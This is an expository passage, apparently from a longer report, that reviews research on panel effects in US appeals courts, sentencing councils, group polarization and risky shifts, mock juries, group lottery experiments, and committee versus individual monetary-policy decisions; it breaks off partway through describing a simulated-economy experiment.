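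In some areas the shift was much larger. In industry challenges to environmental rules, Republican appointees sided with the agency 27 percent of the time on all-Republican panels, 50 percent with one Democratic appointee and 63 percent with two. In affirmative action cases, lone Republican appointees voted to uphold the programme 65 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for lone Democratic appointees.

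In other areas, Sunstein and colleagues found no effect. Republican and Democratic appointees voted much alike in criminal appeals, in claims that the government had taken private property without paying for it, and in challenges to Congress's power over interstate commerce, so the mix of appointees on a panel made no difference.

In abortion and death penalty cases, by contrast, the other judges on a panel had little influence on how a judge voted. Democratic appointees voted for abortion rights 70 percent of the time and Republican appointees 49 percent. The rate for Democratic appointees was 68 percent when they sat with two Republican appointees and 73 percent when they sat with two Democratic ones. Sunstein and colleagues think judges hold their views on these subjects too firmly for other panel members to change them.

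These figures describe contested areas of law and published opinions, which courts mostly reserve for harder cases, so a sample of routine appeals would show smaller effects. Kastellec (2011), in *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time*, used a random sample of published decisions from 1961 to 2002 and found that all-Republican and all-Democratic panels began to diverge only in the 1980s. He found that the influence of colleagues was also recent and occurred mostly among Democratic appointees.

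In *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026) extended the record to about 380,000 published cases from 1925 to 2025, using a language model to apply the older study's coding rules. They date the divergence to the 1970s. By the 2020s, all-Republican panels reached conservative outcomes over 20 percentage points more often than all-Democratic panels.

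Circuits vary in the same way as periods do. Sunstein and colleagues found that judges generally influenced their fellow panel members more in circuits where the two parties' appointees were further apart, with a correlation of 0.70. The choice of panel members therefore matters most when the people available already disagree.

### Why colleagues matter

The simplest of several competing explanations is persuasion. If two judges think a claim is weak and nobody in the room argues for it, the third may reasonably conclude the same.

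Judges may also dislike dissenting. A dissent takes time to write, rarely changes the result and can cause tension among people who will work together for years. Sunstein and colleagues describe an unspoken bargain in many courts, under which judges dissent only when they disagree strongly. A judge who follows this bargain will sign rulings she would not have made alone.

An outnumbered judge can also influence her two colleagues through the possibility of a dissent. They may follow precedent because, if they depart from it, her dissent may draw the attention of the full court or the Supreme Court. Cross and Tiller tested this whistleblower explanation in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998). They studied how the D.C. Circuit applied the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts were to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Kastellec reports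 that having a judge whose preferences differed from the majority's made a panel more likely to uphold agency decisions that it would normally have opposed.

Finally, panel members may be considering how the full court would react, since a panel that goes too far risks a rehearing if most of the circuit's judges lean the other way. Kim examined this possibility in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* (2009), which Cohen and Dehejia cite as evidence that judges respond strategically to the political makeup of the whole circuit.

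The explanations differ on which judges should change their votes, so researchers can test them. If judges just dislike dissenting, the outnumbered judge gives way, and the other two decide as they would have without her. If she persuades or threatens them, their votes change and so may the outcome. A whistleblower's threat should work only when precedent is on her side. If the panel worries about the full court, panels with the same makeup should decide differently when the majority in the rest of the circuit changes.

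In the 2004 data, judges in the majority also voted differently depending on who the third judge was. A Republican appointee with one Republican colleague voted liberally 35 percent of the time if the third judge was a Democratic appointee, and 30 percent if the third was also a Republican appointee. A Democratic appointee with one Democratic colleague voted liberally 51 percent of the time if the third judge was a Republican appointee, and 63 percent if the third was also a Democratic appointee. Reluctance to dissent cannot explain these shifts, because two judges who agree can always outvote the third.

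The reason they moved is less clear. The votes would look the same whether the outsider moderated the other two or three like-minded judges pushed one another further when she was absent. Psychologists call the second effect group polarization.

Studies of judges' sex also give some evidence that a panel member can persuade the majority, though the results are mixed. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Boyd, Epstein and Martin found that male judges were significantly more likely to rule for the plaintiff in sex-discrimination cases when a woman sat on the panel. Two earlier studies that Kastellec cites had similar results. But in 470 sexual harassment cases, Sunstein and colleagues found that neither a judge's own sex nor that of her colleagues predicted the vote.

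Dissents give a clearer view of the silent disagreement on panels. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler counted 2,241 dissents and 31,381 majority opinions in published cases from 2017 to 2025, or about one dissent for every 14 majority opinions. Judges appointed by President Trump wrote about 15 dissents for every 100 majority opinions, compared with about 4 for other Republican appointees, although these raw counts do not adjust for the panels the judges sat on.

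On panels with two Democratic appointees, a Trump appointee voted conservatively about 4 percentage points more often than another Republican appointee, but the difference in the panels' outcomes was not statistically significant. So when other outnumbered judges vote with the majority, some are probably just choosing not to dissent. The result also counts somewhat against the whistleblower explanation, since a judge who is readier to dissent should be a greater threat and should change outcomes more. However, the estimate for outcomes is too imprecise to rule out an effect of up to about 4 points.

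An outnumbered judge may win concessions that don't show up in vote counts, such as more moderate wording, in return for her vote. Sunstein and colleagues raised this possibility but had data only on votes. Hinkle (2017), in *Panel Effects and Opinion Crafting in the US Courts of Appeals*, examined how judges used binding precedent in published search-and-seizure opinions from 1953 to 2010 when they wrote for panels that included colleagues from the other party. She found that colleagues influenced the drafting as well as the votes. Published opinions bind later panels in the same circuit, so an outnumbered judge who loses a case may still affect later ones.

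None of the explanations fits all the evidence. Reluctance to dissent accounts for part of the outnumbered judge's shift, but something else must explain why the majority judges shift too.

### A panel reviewing one judge

In an appeal, too, several people check one person's decision. Cohen and Dehejia used more than 400,000 cases from 1985 to 2020 to study whether panels are easier on trial judges from their own side. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs included unpublished decisions, which make up much of the courts' work.

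Their March 2026 revision also models a panel's decision to overturn a ruling together with its decision to publish its opinion. Politics could influence both, so a study that looked only at published reversals might mistake a difference in what panels publish for a difference in how they rule.

Since 2000, all-Republican panels have overturned about 39 percent of rulings by Republican-nominated trial judges in published cases. The rate is about 1.5 percentage points higher with one Democratic appointee on the panel, 4.5 points higher with two, and 8.9 points higher with three. The panel a litigant draws therefore affects the chance of success across a very broad range of cases, though less than in the contested areas that Sunstein and colleagues chose to study.

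Favouritism is smaller on three-judge panels. All-Democratic panels overturned trial judges nominated by Republicans about 1.6 points more often than those nominated by Democrats. All-Republican panels overturned Democratic nominees about 1.3 points more often than Republican ones. Cohen and Dehejia found no significant effect before 2000. The later effect also appeared among judges who had taken office before then, so at least part of it comes from sitting judges changing their behaviour. It was strongest in ideological cases, which suggests that panels were mostly reacting to rulings they disagreed with, not favouring allies.

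A panel that favours its own side is a less independent check on the trial judge, but a gap of one or two points is a small loss. The researchers needed a very large sample to find the gap, and an earlier study of about 4,500 cases found no significant effect.

### Moderate votes, uncertain outcomes

Judges moderate their votes on mixed panels, which might suggest that panels make outcomes more predictable. Sunstein and colleagues tested how much of the difference between panels comes from vote-counting. In the areas where panel makeup affected outcomes, Republican appointees voted liberally 34 percent of the time and Democratic appointees 50 percent. The middle column below shows how often each panel would reach a liberal outcome if its members voted independently at those rates, and the last column shows how often it did.

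| Panel | Liberal outcomes if votes were independent | Actual liberal outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 27% | 29% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 34% | 36% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 42% | 49% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 50% | 64% |

If the judges voted independently, the two kinds of one-party panel would differ by 23 points. The actual gap was 35 points, so the judges' influence on one another widened it by about half. Most of the extra 12 points came from panels with a Democratic majority.

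Suppose a large court has equal numbers of Republican and Democratic appointees and draws panels at random. One panel in eight will have three Republican appointees, one in eight will have three Democratic appointees, and the rest will be mixed. At the actual rates in the table, the chance of a liberal outcome has a standard deviation across panels of about 10.5 percentage points. It would be about 7 if the judges voted independently, and 8 if the court drew one judge who voted at the average rate for his or her party.

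On these figures, the panels did not reduce the variance from judges' party, and they may have increased it. The comparison with one judge is rough, because nobody has observed these judges deciding appeals alone. Their votes on panels already reflect their colleagues' influence, so the two parties' appointees might differ by more than 16 points if they sat alone. If that gap were about 21 points, a panel would vary as much as one judge, and if it were larger, the panel would vary less. Judges also differ in ways unrelated to party, and a panel may average out more of that variance.

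In 1999, Tiller and Cross proposed requiring at least one appointee from each party on every panel. Kastellec doubts that this would achieve much, because the White House has changed hands often enough in recent decades that most panels are already mixed. But in the evenly divided court above, one-party panels make up only a quarter of the total and still produce about 70 percent of the variance between panels, because their decisions are more extreme. Requiring mixed panels would cut the standard deviation from 10.5 to 6.5 points.

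These studies measure how much judges influence one another, not whether their decisions are correct, because they have no independent record of the right answers. When a Republican appointee sides with an environmental agency 63 percent of the time instead of 27 percent, her colleagues may be correcting her mistakes or causing new ones. For the same reason, the studies cannot test Condorcet's theorem.

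Cross and Tiller came closest to testing whether rulings were correct, because they asked whether panels followed the Supreme Court's *Chevron* doctrine. But a ruling can follow a doctrine and still be wrong, and the Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

### One judge with and without advice

The best way to compare one judge with several would be to assign similar cases to one or the other at random. This is not possible in the federal courts, because trial judges sit alone, appeal judges sit in panels, and the two levels answer different questions. Criminal sentencing provides a partial substitute. By the 1970s, four federal trial courts had sentencing councils, in which judges met to discuss the sentences they planned to impose. The judge in charge of each case still made the final decision, so the council was only advisory.

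Because several judges considered the same defendant, a sentencing council also worked like the noise audits Kahneman later described. Diamond and Zeisel used this feature to study the councils in Chicago and Brooklyn in *Sentencing Councils* (1975). They found that hearing colleagues' opinions removed only about 10 percent of the disparity in the cases each council heard.

The Federal Judicial Center's *The Effects of Sentencing Councils on Sentencing Disparity* (1981) gives a less favourable picture. It used 8,520 cases from the mid-1950s to 1969 to measure how much sentences for the same crime varied before and after councils began in Chicago, Detroit and Brooklyn. Philadelphia, which had no council, was included for comparison. Of 30 combinations of court, crime and type of sentence, disparity fell in seven, rose in eight and did not change in fifteen.

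In Chicago, disparity fell in four of nine categories and rose in one, while in Brooklyn it fell in none of twelve and rose in six. Chicago's judges tried hard to reach consensus. Brooklyn's three-judge council went through many cases quickly while other judges waited their turn, and its members showed little concern when they disagreed. The researchers suggest that such meetings may make judges more aware of their differences without giving them a reason to resolve those differences. With only three councils to compare, they treat this as a possibility, not a finding.

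The two Brooklyn studies measured different things, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Diamond and Zeisel's 1975 study looked at whether judges moved closer together on the same defendant after talking. The Federal Judicial Center's 1981 study compared sentences for different defendants over more than a decade, when the mix of offenders and judges could also have changed. The 1975 study is therefore better evidence of how discussion affects the judges who take part, while the 1981 study shows that introducing a council does not reliably make a whole court more consistent.

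Diamond and Zeisel also suggested going further by requiring the sentencing judge to adopt the median of the recommended sentences. The panel would then decide the sentence instead of advising on it, and sentences would vary less even if no judge changed her mind.

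## Does discussion push groups towards more extreme risks?

Psychologists came across group polarization in the 1960s while studying how much risk groups will take. It may explain why appeal panels of three Democratic appointees reached liberal outcomes more often than their members' usual voting rates would predict.

### The risky shift

Before 1961, most social psychologists expected groups to compromise and to be more cautious than their members, according to *Choice Shifts in Groups* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2006). *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that groups were less cautious than their members. Stoner used a questionnaire that the psychologists Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan had designed for individuals. In each of its twelve short stories, known as choice dilemmas,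 someone must choose between a safe course and a more attractive one that may fail.

In the first story, an electrical engineer, married with one child, works for a large electronics corporation. He has a job for life, a modest but adequate salary and a good pension, but his pay is unlikely to rise much. A small new company with a highly uncertain future offers him a job that would pay more at the start and might give him a share in the ownership if the company survives its larger competitors. Participants imagine they are advising him and tick the lowest chance of the company proving sound at which he should take the job: 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 in 10. They can also answer that he should refuse whatever the odds.

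The other stories include a man with a heart ailment who could have an operation that might kill him, a football captain who can settle for a tie or gamble on a win, and a prisoner of war thinking of escape. A lower answer means the participant would accept more risk.

Participants first answered alone, then discussed each story in a small group and had to agree on one answer. Stoner's groups tended to accept lower odds of success than their members had on average. Wallach, Kogan and Bem (1962), in *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking*, found the same with groups of men and groups of women. Members' private answers after the discussion were also riskier than their first ones, so they had not simply given way to reach agreement. The shift averaged a little under one point per story, for example from a 6 in 10 chance to slightly more than 5 in 10.

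These answers had no real consequences for participants, so the same team looked for the shift in experiments that did. In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups*, male students won or lost money by solving problems, and in *Group Decision-Making Under Risk of Aversive Consequences*, failure meant physical pain and lost earnings. In both studies, groups took more risk than their members did individually.

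The researchers thought the cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group share the blame for a bad choice and so fear failure less than someone deciding alone. In *The Roles of Information, Discussion, and Consensus in Group Risk Taking*, Wallach and Kogan (1964) separated the effects of learning one another's answers, talking, and agreeing on a decision. Talking raised risk-taking even when the group did not have to agree. Groups that reached agreement by ballot, without talking, ended up near their members' average.

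### Cautious shifts and group polarization

Groups that discussed one of the twelve stories tended to become more cautious. In that story, a couple who have known each other for a little over a year have begun to quarrel, and their marriage counsellor cannot promise that they would be happy together. Nordhøy in 1962 and Stoner in 1968 found further shifts towards caution. Diffusion of responsibility did not seem able to explain these shifts, since it should always make people bolder.

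Discussion shifted groups towards either risk or caution, depending on where people started. In the early studies, as Eliaz and colleagues summarise them, groups were bolder than their members' average on stories where most people admire the bold choice, and more prudent on stories where most people admire prudence.

The effect also appeared on questions unrelated to risk. In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) asked French secondary-school students to discuss President de Gaulle and then the Americans. The students began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to the Americans, and discussion strengthened both views. Earlier experiments had used tasks such as matching the lengths of lines, and groups had produced conformity. According to EBSCO, a publisher of research guides, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that groups are likely to polarize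 when a subject involves their members personally.

Myers and Lamm reviewed this work in *The Group Polarization Phenomenon* (1976) and gave the effect its usual definition, which is that a group's average opinion tends to become more extreme after discussion, in the direction it leaned before. The risky shift therefore occurs in groups that already lean towards risk. Discussion should make a team of engineers who are eager to launch more eager, and a committee of reluctant safety officers more reluctant.

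In *Risk and conservatism in group decision-making* (1968), Madaras and Bem made groups more cautious by adding a moral conflict to the scenario or by extending the harm from a failure to people who had no part in the decision. They warned against applying the laboratory results to complex decisions. Most choices in this report put outsiders at risk, so the original risky shift is a poor guide to them.

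### Why discussion moves people

Psychologists have two main explanations for polarization. The first is that members hear arguments that are new to them. Suppose each of three engineers knows two good arguments for a launch and one against, and no two engineers know the same argument. Once they have shared what they know, each has six arguments for launching and three against, and is more confident. On this explanation, talking would have changed nothing if all three had known the same arguments from the start.

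The second explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as slightly better than average on whatever quality their group values, such as daring or prudence. When they learn that others are just as daring, they become more daring to stay ahead. If so, learning what others think should be enough on its own to move people. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, whose jury study is described below, cite a 1978 experiment by Myers in which it was.

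*Group Polarization: A Critical Review and Meta-Analysis* (Isenberg, 1986) combined tests of both explanations, using 33 independent effects from 21 published articles. The correlation between the supposed cause and the shift averaged about 0.75 for new arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Isenberg concluded that the two work together and that arguments usually matter more. But his figures come from published experiments, each designed to make one cause strong, so they are weak evidence of how much each contributes in an ordinary meeting.

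The two camps disagreed about what their experiments meant. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the view that arguments alone can explain the effect. It replies to Sanders and Baron, who held that comparing themselves with others makes people want to shift, and that arguments make the shift easier.

Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) added a third cause, the repetition of one's own opinions. They varied how often each member spoke about an issue and how often he or she heard others do so. Repeating an opinion reliably made members more extreme, and the effect was larger in groups whose members reused one another's arguments.

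Whether the shift is an improvement depends on its cause. A group that has heard new, sound arguments knows more than its members did before, and may be right to be more confident. Members gain no evidence from comparing themselves with colleagues or repeating the same point.

When a group is evenly split between two views, social comparison predicts that the halves will move apart, since each compares itself with its own side. New arguments should bring them together, because each half hears what it had been missing. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with such groups, involving 455 undergraduates, in which the halves moved much closer together. Some ordinary polarization also occurred, but it was small in comparison. Discussion therefore pushes a group to an extreme mainly when its members already agree.

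### Juries that had to name a sum

The largest study of the effect concerns punitive damages, the money an American jury can order a defendant to pay as punishment. In *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman recruited 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, and formed 509 mock juries of about six. Members recorded private judgments of a case, discussed it and then gave a joint verdict. Many juries considered the same case, as in a noise audit.

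Juries' dollar awards were less predictable than their members' individual awards. In 21 percent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had written down before discussion. In this early version, the researchers also reported that discussion lowered small awards. In the version they published in 2000, they concluded instead that juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' private figures. They thought that jurors who argue for a larger punishment have the easier case to make.

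Much of the scatter comes from the form of the question. In an earlier study, the same researchers asked 899 people in Austin, Texas, about 28 personal-injury cases. People broadly agreed when they rated how outrageous each defendant's conduct was from 0 to 6, but not when they chose dollar amounts. The median of twelve people's dollar figures was a poor guide to the median of another twelve. The dollar scale has a bottom but no top, and no standard case to anchor it, so discussion can push a high award much further up than it can push a low award down. The Phoenix juries handled a bounded punishment scale well.

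Exxon paid for the research while appealing against a $5 billion punitive award for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, so it had an obvious interest in evidence that juries are erratic. The researchers say that Exxon bears no responsibility for their conclusions. The numerical results are specific enough for others to check, but they came from mock juries with nothing at stake.

Other panels should therefore avoid open-ended scales. A panel's estimate of the chance of a disaster can't exceed 100 percent, but its estimate of the number of possible deaths has no upper limit to restrain it.

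### Agreement within groups, distance between them

Unlike the mixed Phoenix juries, the groups in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) were made up of people who already agreed. The researchers recruited 63 citizens of Colorado, some from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the rest from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The researchers compared each person's private answers before and after the discussion.

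Participants from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Views within each group became more similar, while the gap between the cities grew. The researchers had screened participants to make sure they fitted their city's reputation, so the experiment shows what happens in like-minded groups but doesn't show how common such groups are. Sunstein (2009) argues that the effect is strongest when a group cuts itself off from outsiders and learns to distrust them, because nothing then interrupts the shift.

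A formula shows when this makes decisions less consistent. Suppose, as before, that people's opinions have variance s² and a group has n members, but let r now measure how much members of a group resemble one another compared with people in other groups. Suppose also that discussion multiplies the distance between the group's average opinion and a neutral point by k. A group whose average is 1 point on the risky side of neutral would finish 1.3 points from it if k is 1.3. The variance between groups after discussion is then

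k² × s² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r].

The term in brackets is the same as in the formula for averaging estimates. Discussion multiplies every group's deviation by k, which multiplies the variance by k².

One person's opinion has variance s², so group opinions vary more than individual ones only if k² times the bracket is more than 1. For six people drawn at random, r is 0 and the bracket is 1/6, so discussion would have to multiply the group's lean by about 2.4. If r is 0.5, the bracket is 0.58 and multiplying the lean by 1.31 is enough. If r is 0.8, as it might be when each group comes from one side of a political divide, 1.1 is enough.

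With moderate polarization, a randomly drawn panel is therefore still more consistent than a single person, but a like-minded panel can be less consistent. Averaging private estimates without discussion keeps k at 1. *Group Judgments* (Sunstein, 2004) compares this method with deliberation.

But if nearly everyone in a company favours release, any panel drawn from its staff will lean that way, and discussion will add to the bias that all such panels share.

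### Groups choosing between real lotteries

Economists later tested groups with lotteries that paid cash. Their usual tool is a menu that Holt and Laury introduced in 2002. Each row offers a choice between a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10 percent in the first row to 100 percent in the last. Most people begin with the safer lottery and then switch to the riskier one, and the later they switch, the more they dislike risk. Someone who cared only about average winnings would switch in the 50 percent row.

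Baker, Laury and Williams (2008), in *Comparing Small-Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery-Choice Experiments*, gave menus of this kind to individuals and to separate groups of three. The average switching point did not differ significantly between them. In a second experiment, the same people chose alone, then in a group, then alone again. Groups chose the safer lottery more often than their members had on average when first choosing alone, and the group experience changed what members chose afterwards.

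Shupp and Williams (2008), in *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, found that groups were more cautious than the average individual in lotteries with a high risk of losing, but tended to be less cautious when the risk was low. Groups also differed less from one another than individuals did, as the formula predicts when group members have not chosen each other.

In *Group and Individual Risk Preferences* (Masclet and colleagues, 2009), anonymous groups voted on lotteries until they were unanimous. Groups chose the safer lottery more often than individuals did when the chance of winning was low. Members who liked risk more than the rest of their group were the most likely to change their votes. *Group risk-taking under various group decision schemes* compared majority rule, unanimity and a required minimum number of supporters over 60 rounds, and also found a slight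 shift towards caution.

Some of these shifts may come from how groups combine their members' preferences, without anyone changing their mind. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2013), in *How Individual Preferences Get Aggregated in Groups*, found that the median member, whose preference lies in the middle, had a significant influence on a group's choice between lotteries. Researchers often compare the group's choice with the mean of its members' choices, which can differ from the median. Suppose three people would advise the engineer to move at minimum odds of 3, 4 and 8 in 10. Their mean is 5. If the group settles on the middle answer, 4, it appears to have made a risky shift of one point, about the size found in the 1962 experiment. With answers of 2, 6 and 7, the mean is again 5, but the middle answer is 6, so the group appears to have become more cautious. Wallach and Kogan's silent groups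 came out near the average, so the median's influence probably cannot explain all of the original shift.

Groups have a clearer advantage on questions that have a right answer. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments in which groups made fewer reasoning errors than individuals. In one, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or both a bank teller and an active feminist. The second cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Among people answering alone, 58 percent got it wrong, compared with 26 percent of groups of three.

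The advantage is smaller when nobody can prove the answer. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* separates problems with a demonstrably correct answer from matters of judgment, where one member cannot prove another wrong. It cites earlier experiments in which groups violated the standard theory of choice under risk as often as individuals did. An engineer may be able to demonstrate whether a rocket part will fail at a given temperature, but not how large a chance of failure is worth taking.

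The early researchers also found risky shifts when money or pain was at stake, so real money alone does not explain why the later groups were more cautious than those of the 1960s. The early money task rewarded problem-solving skill, and a group of young men may have admired boldness there more than in a game of chance. None of these experiments varied only the size of the stakes, and none had stakes close to those of a launch or a drug approval.

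### Bets, mutual funds and company boards

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly found that groups are more moderate than individuals. Each year people in Alaska bet on exactly when the ice on the Tanana River will break up, and the winners share the prize. Some bet alone and others in groups. Adams and Ferreira (2010), in *Moderation in Groups*, compared the guesses and found that groups were less likely to choose extreme dates.

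In *Is a Team Different from the Sum of Its Parts?*, Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi (2011) compared mutual funds run by teams with those run by a single manager. Teams followed less extreme investment styles, spread their holdings over more industries and were less likely to end a year with a very good or very bad result.

Studies of companies compare chief executives who face little opposition with those who must persuade others. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, classed a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the firm, held several of the top titles or was the only insider on the board. Firms with powerful chief executives had more variable stock returns. Cheng (2008), in *Board Size and the Variability of Corporate Performance*, found that firms with larger boards had less variable returns and profits. He suggests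 that larger boards must compromise more to reach agreement, so they approve fewer extreme projects.

None of these researchers could assign people to groups at random. Friends who bet together may differ from people who bet alone, and a fund company may give its boldest strategies to a single star manager. A young, risky firm often has a small board and a founder in charge, so its returns would vary widely whoever made the decisions. The researchers adjusted for differences they could measure, such as a firm's size and age, but the remaining differences could produce part of the pattern.

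The field evidence still carries weight because the results agree across four quite different settings and simple averaging predicts them. Fund managers and directors usually hold different views, so r in the formula is low, and discussion would have to push them much further in the direction they already lean to outweigh the averaging. The Colorado groups had no members with opposing views to moderate the average.

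Moderate results are not necessarily good, and the variability of a firm's returns does not measure harm to people outside the firm, which is the main worry about a decision that cannot be undone.

### What happens if the group cannot agree

The decision rule may push a group's members towards risk or caution even if they learn nothing from one another. Eliaz and colleagues show how, starting from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953. Most people prefer a 10 percent chance of 500 million francs to an 11 percent chance of 100 million. Most also prefer a certain 100 million to a lottery with a 10 percent chance of 500 million, an 89 percent chance of 100 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. These preferences are inconsistent because both choices involve the same trade, an 11 percent chance of 100 million in exchange for a 10 percent chance of 500 million and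 a 1 percent chance of nothing. A small chance of getting nothing seems worse when the alternative is certain.

We can describe such people as giving bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant. Suppose a project has an 80 percent chance of success and yields 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A panel member might treat that chance as 0.8 squared, or 64 percent. Alone, she would be indifferent between the project and a safe alternative that yields 0.64.

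Now suppose that she is on a panel and her vote has an even chance of deciding the matter. If it does not, the panel will choose the safe alternative. A vote for safety gives her 0.64 for certain. A vote for the project leaves her with a 50 percent chance of the safe alternative, a 40 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of failure. She has a 90 percent chance of getting at least 0.64 and a 40 percent chance of the remaining 0.36, and after squaring the chances she values this at

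0.64 × 0.9² + 0.36 × 0.4² = 0.576.

She therefore votes for safety. If the panel would otherwise choose the project, she votes for the project, because that gives her the project for certain, worth 0.64, while voting for safety gives her the same even mixture as before, worth 0.576. Her information and her attitude to risk have not changed. She dislikes being unsure which option she will face, so she leans towards what the panel will probably do anyway.

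In this example, the change comes when the panel is equally likely to choose either option without her. Eliaz and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists for everyone whose choices follow Allais's pattern. Their model therefore predicts a cautious shift when all members must agree to leave a safe position, and a risky shift when all must agree to stop a risky course.

The prediction fits the lottery experiments fairly well. When the chance of winning is low, each member can expect the others to choose the safer lottery, and groups do shift towards caution. When the chance is high, members expect the opposite, and Shupp and Williams found groups less cautious than individuals. But group polarization predicts the same pattern, so these results do not distinguish between the two explanations. The clearest test of the model would hold members' opinions fixed and vary only what happens if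 they fail to agree. Eliaz and colleagues suggest that couples should invest more cautiously than single people, because both partners must accept a risky investment, but they knew of no data on the question.

The model also applies only to members who are close to indifferent, since someone convinced that a project is dangerous will vote against it under either rule. Even so, an organisation can choose the default, and a launch date that stands until somebody objects gives undecided members a reason to go along.

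### Extreme decisions that the evidence justifies

A group can also be right to take a more extreme position than any of its members would take alone. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, assumes that members want the same thing, hold different pieces of evidence and share them fully. He shows that even then, an observer usually cannot tell from the members' separate recommendations whether the group's decision was sensible.

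The three reviewers from the earlier calculations show why. The odds that an item is safe start at 19 to 1, and one clean check raises them to 85.5 to 1. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false rejection, approval requires odds of more than 100 to 1, so a reviewer working alone should block the item even after a clean check. If all three reviewers find nothing wrong, each will therefore recommend blocking it. When they compare findings, the three clean checks together raise the odds to about 1,730 to 1, and they should approve it. The group changes its decision because it has combined its evidence, though someone who saw only three recommendations to block followed by an approval might conclude that discussion had made it reckless.

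Forecasts work in the same way. The best combined forecast need not lie between the individual ones, a question Sobel (2014) examines. If it rains on half of all days and two forecasters, using separate evidence, each put the chance of rain at 70 percent, the best combined estimate is about 84 percent.

Sobel finds that polarization is especially likely when a fully informed person would choose one of two options. For example, investors who are unsure about a risky asset put a little money into it, and those who learn that its prospects are good put in a lot. A launch decision is similar, because people with partial evidence hedge and ask for more tests, while strong evidence should settle the matter. When the task is to estimate a quantity, such as the number of balls in an urn, a group may end up more moderate than its members, although Sobel finds many natural conditions in which it will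 not.

Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, show that, under certain conditions, groups' optimal decisions vary more than individuals' do. Groups are better informed than individuals, so they respond more strongly to the facts of each case, and their decisions differ more from one case to the next. This variation is desirable, unlike the scatter that Schkade and colleagues found among juries that considered the same case.

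The field results do not fit this theory well. If teams of fund managers pooled their evidence perfectly, they should sometimes have made bolder bets than single managers, but they made milder ones. Teams may share less evidence than the theory assumes, or compromise between their views when they should combine their evidence. Selection could also hide the effect.

Shared evidence weakens this argument too. If all three reviewers relied on the same test report, the odds remain 85.5 to 1, and they should still block the item. If they count the report three times, they will overestimate the odds that the item is safe by a factor of about 20.

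## Do committees set interest rates better than individuals?

Central banks make a better test than appeal courts or lottery choices, because others can check how well they meet their aim. Nobody can say which court rulings were correct, or how much risk a group ought to take in a lottery. A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, mainly to keep inflation near a target. A higher rate lowers inflation and raises unemployment, both with a delay. Some countries have given this decision to one person and others to a committee, and a few have switched.

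Britain's Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, set interest rates alone until May 1997, when a new committee at the Bank of England took over (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005, *Committees Versus Individuals*). New Zealand's central bank governor decided alone until 2019, according to the magazine Al Majalla. Israel's governor still had sole responsibility when Berger and Nitsch wrote *Too Many Cooks?* (2010). *How Central Banks Take Decisions* counts more than 80 central banks with committees and, relying on a survey from 2000, reports that no country had gone back to one person.

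The trend toward committees shows what governments prefer, which may not be what works best. The switches are also hard to interpret. Britain moved the decision from one politician to an independent committee, so independence may explain any improvement. New Zealand's governor was already independent, but the new committee had been at work for only about a year when the pandemic began to disrupt prices worldwide. Researchers have therefore also run laboratory experiments, where they can change only the number of people making the decision.

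### An urn and a simulated economy

The economist Alan Blinder served as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and left thinking that committees compromise and are slow to move. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) tested whether groups are slower than individuals and whether they decide better. Its two experiments each had 20 sessions of five students, mostly Princeton undergraduates. The same students did the same task alone and together, so differences in ability between people could not explain the results.

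In the first experiment, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that began half blue and half red. Just before one of the first ten draws, chosen at random, the mix changed to 70 percent of one colour. The students did not know when this would happen or which colour would dominate. They could watch up to 40 draws before guessing the colour, and their guess ended the round. They started each round with 40 points, gained 60 for a correct guess, and lost 1 for each draw between the change and their guess, whether they guessed early or late. A correct guess seven draws after the change scored 93, and a wrong one scored 33.

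Students played 10 rounds alone, 30 as a group, 10 alone, 30 as a group and 10 alone. Groups could talk as much as they liked. In one block of group rounds, three of the five members had to agree, and in the other, all five had to. Half the groups started with each rule.

The second experiment put students with some training in economics in charge of a simulated economy for 20 quarters at a time. Two equations governed it, and the students never saw them:

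unemployment − 5 = 0.6 × (last quarter's unemployment − 5) + 0.3 × (last quarter's real interest rate − 5) − shock + noise

inflation = weighted average of the last four quarters' inflation − 0.5 × (last quarter's unemployment − 5) + noise

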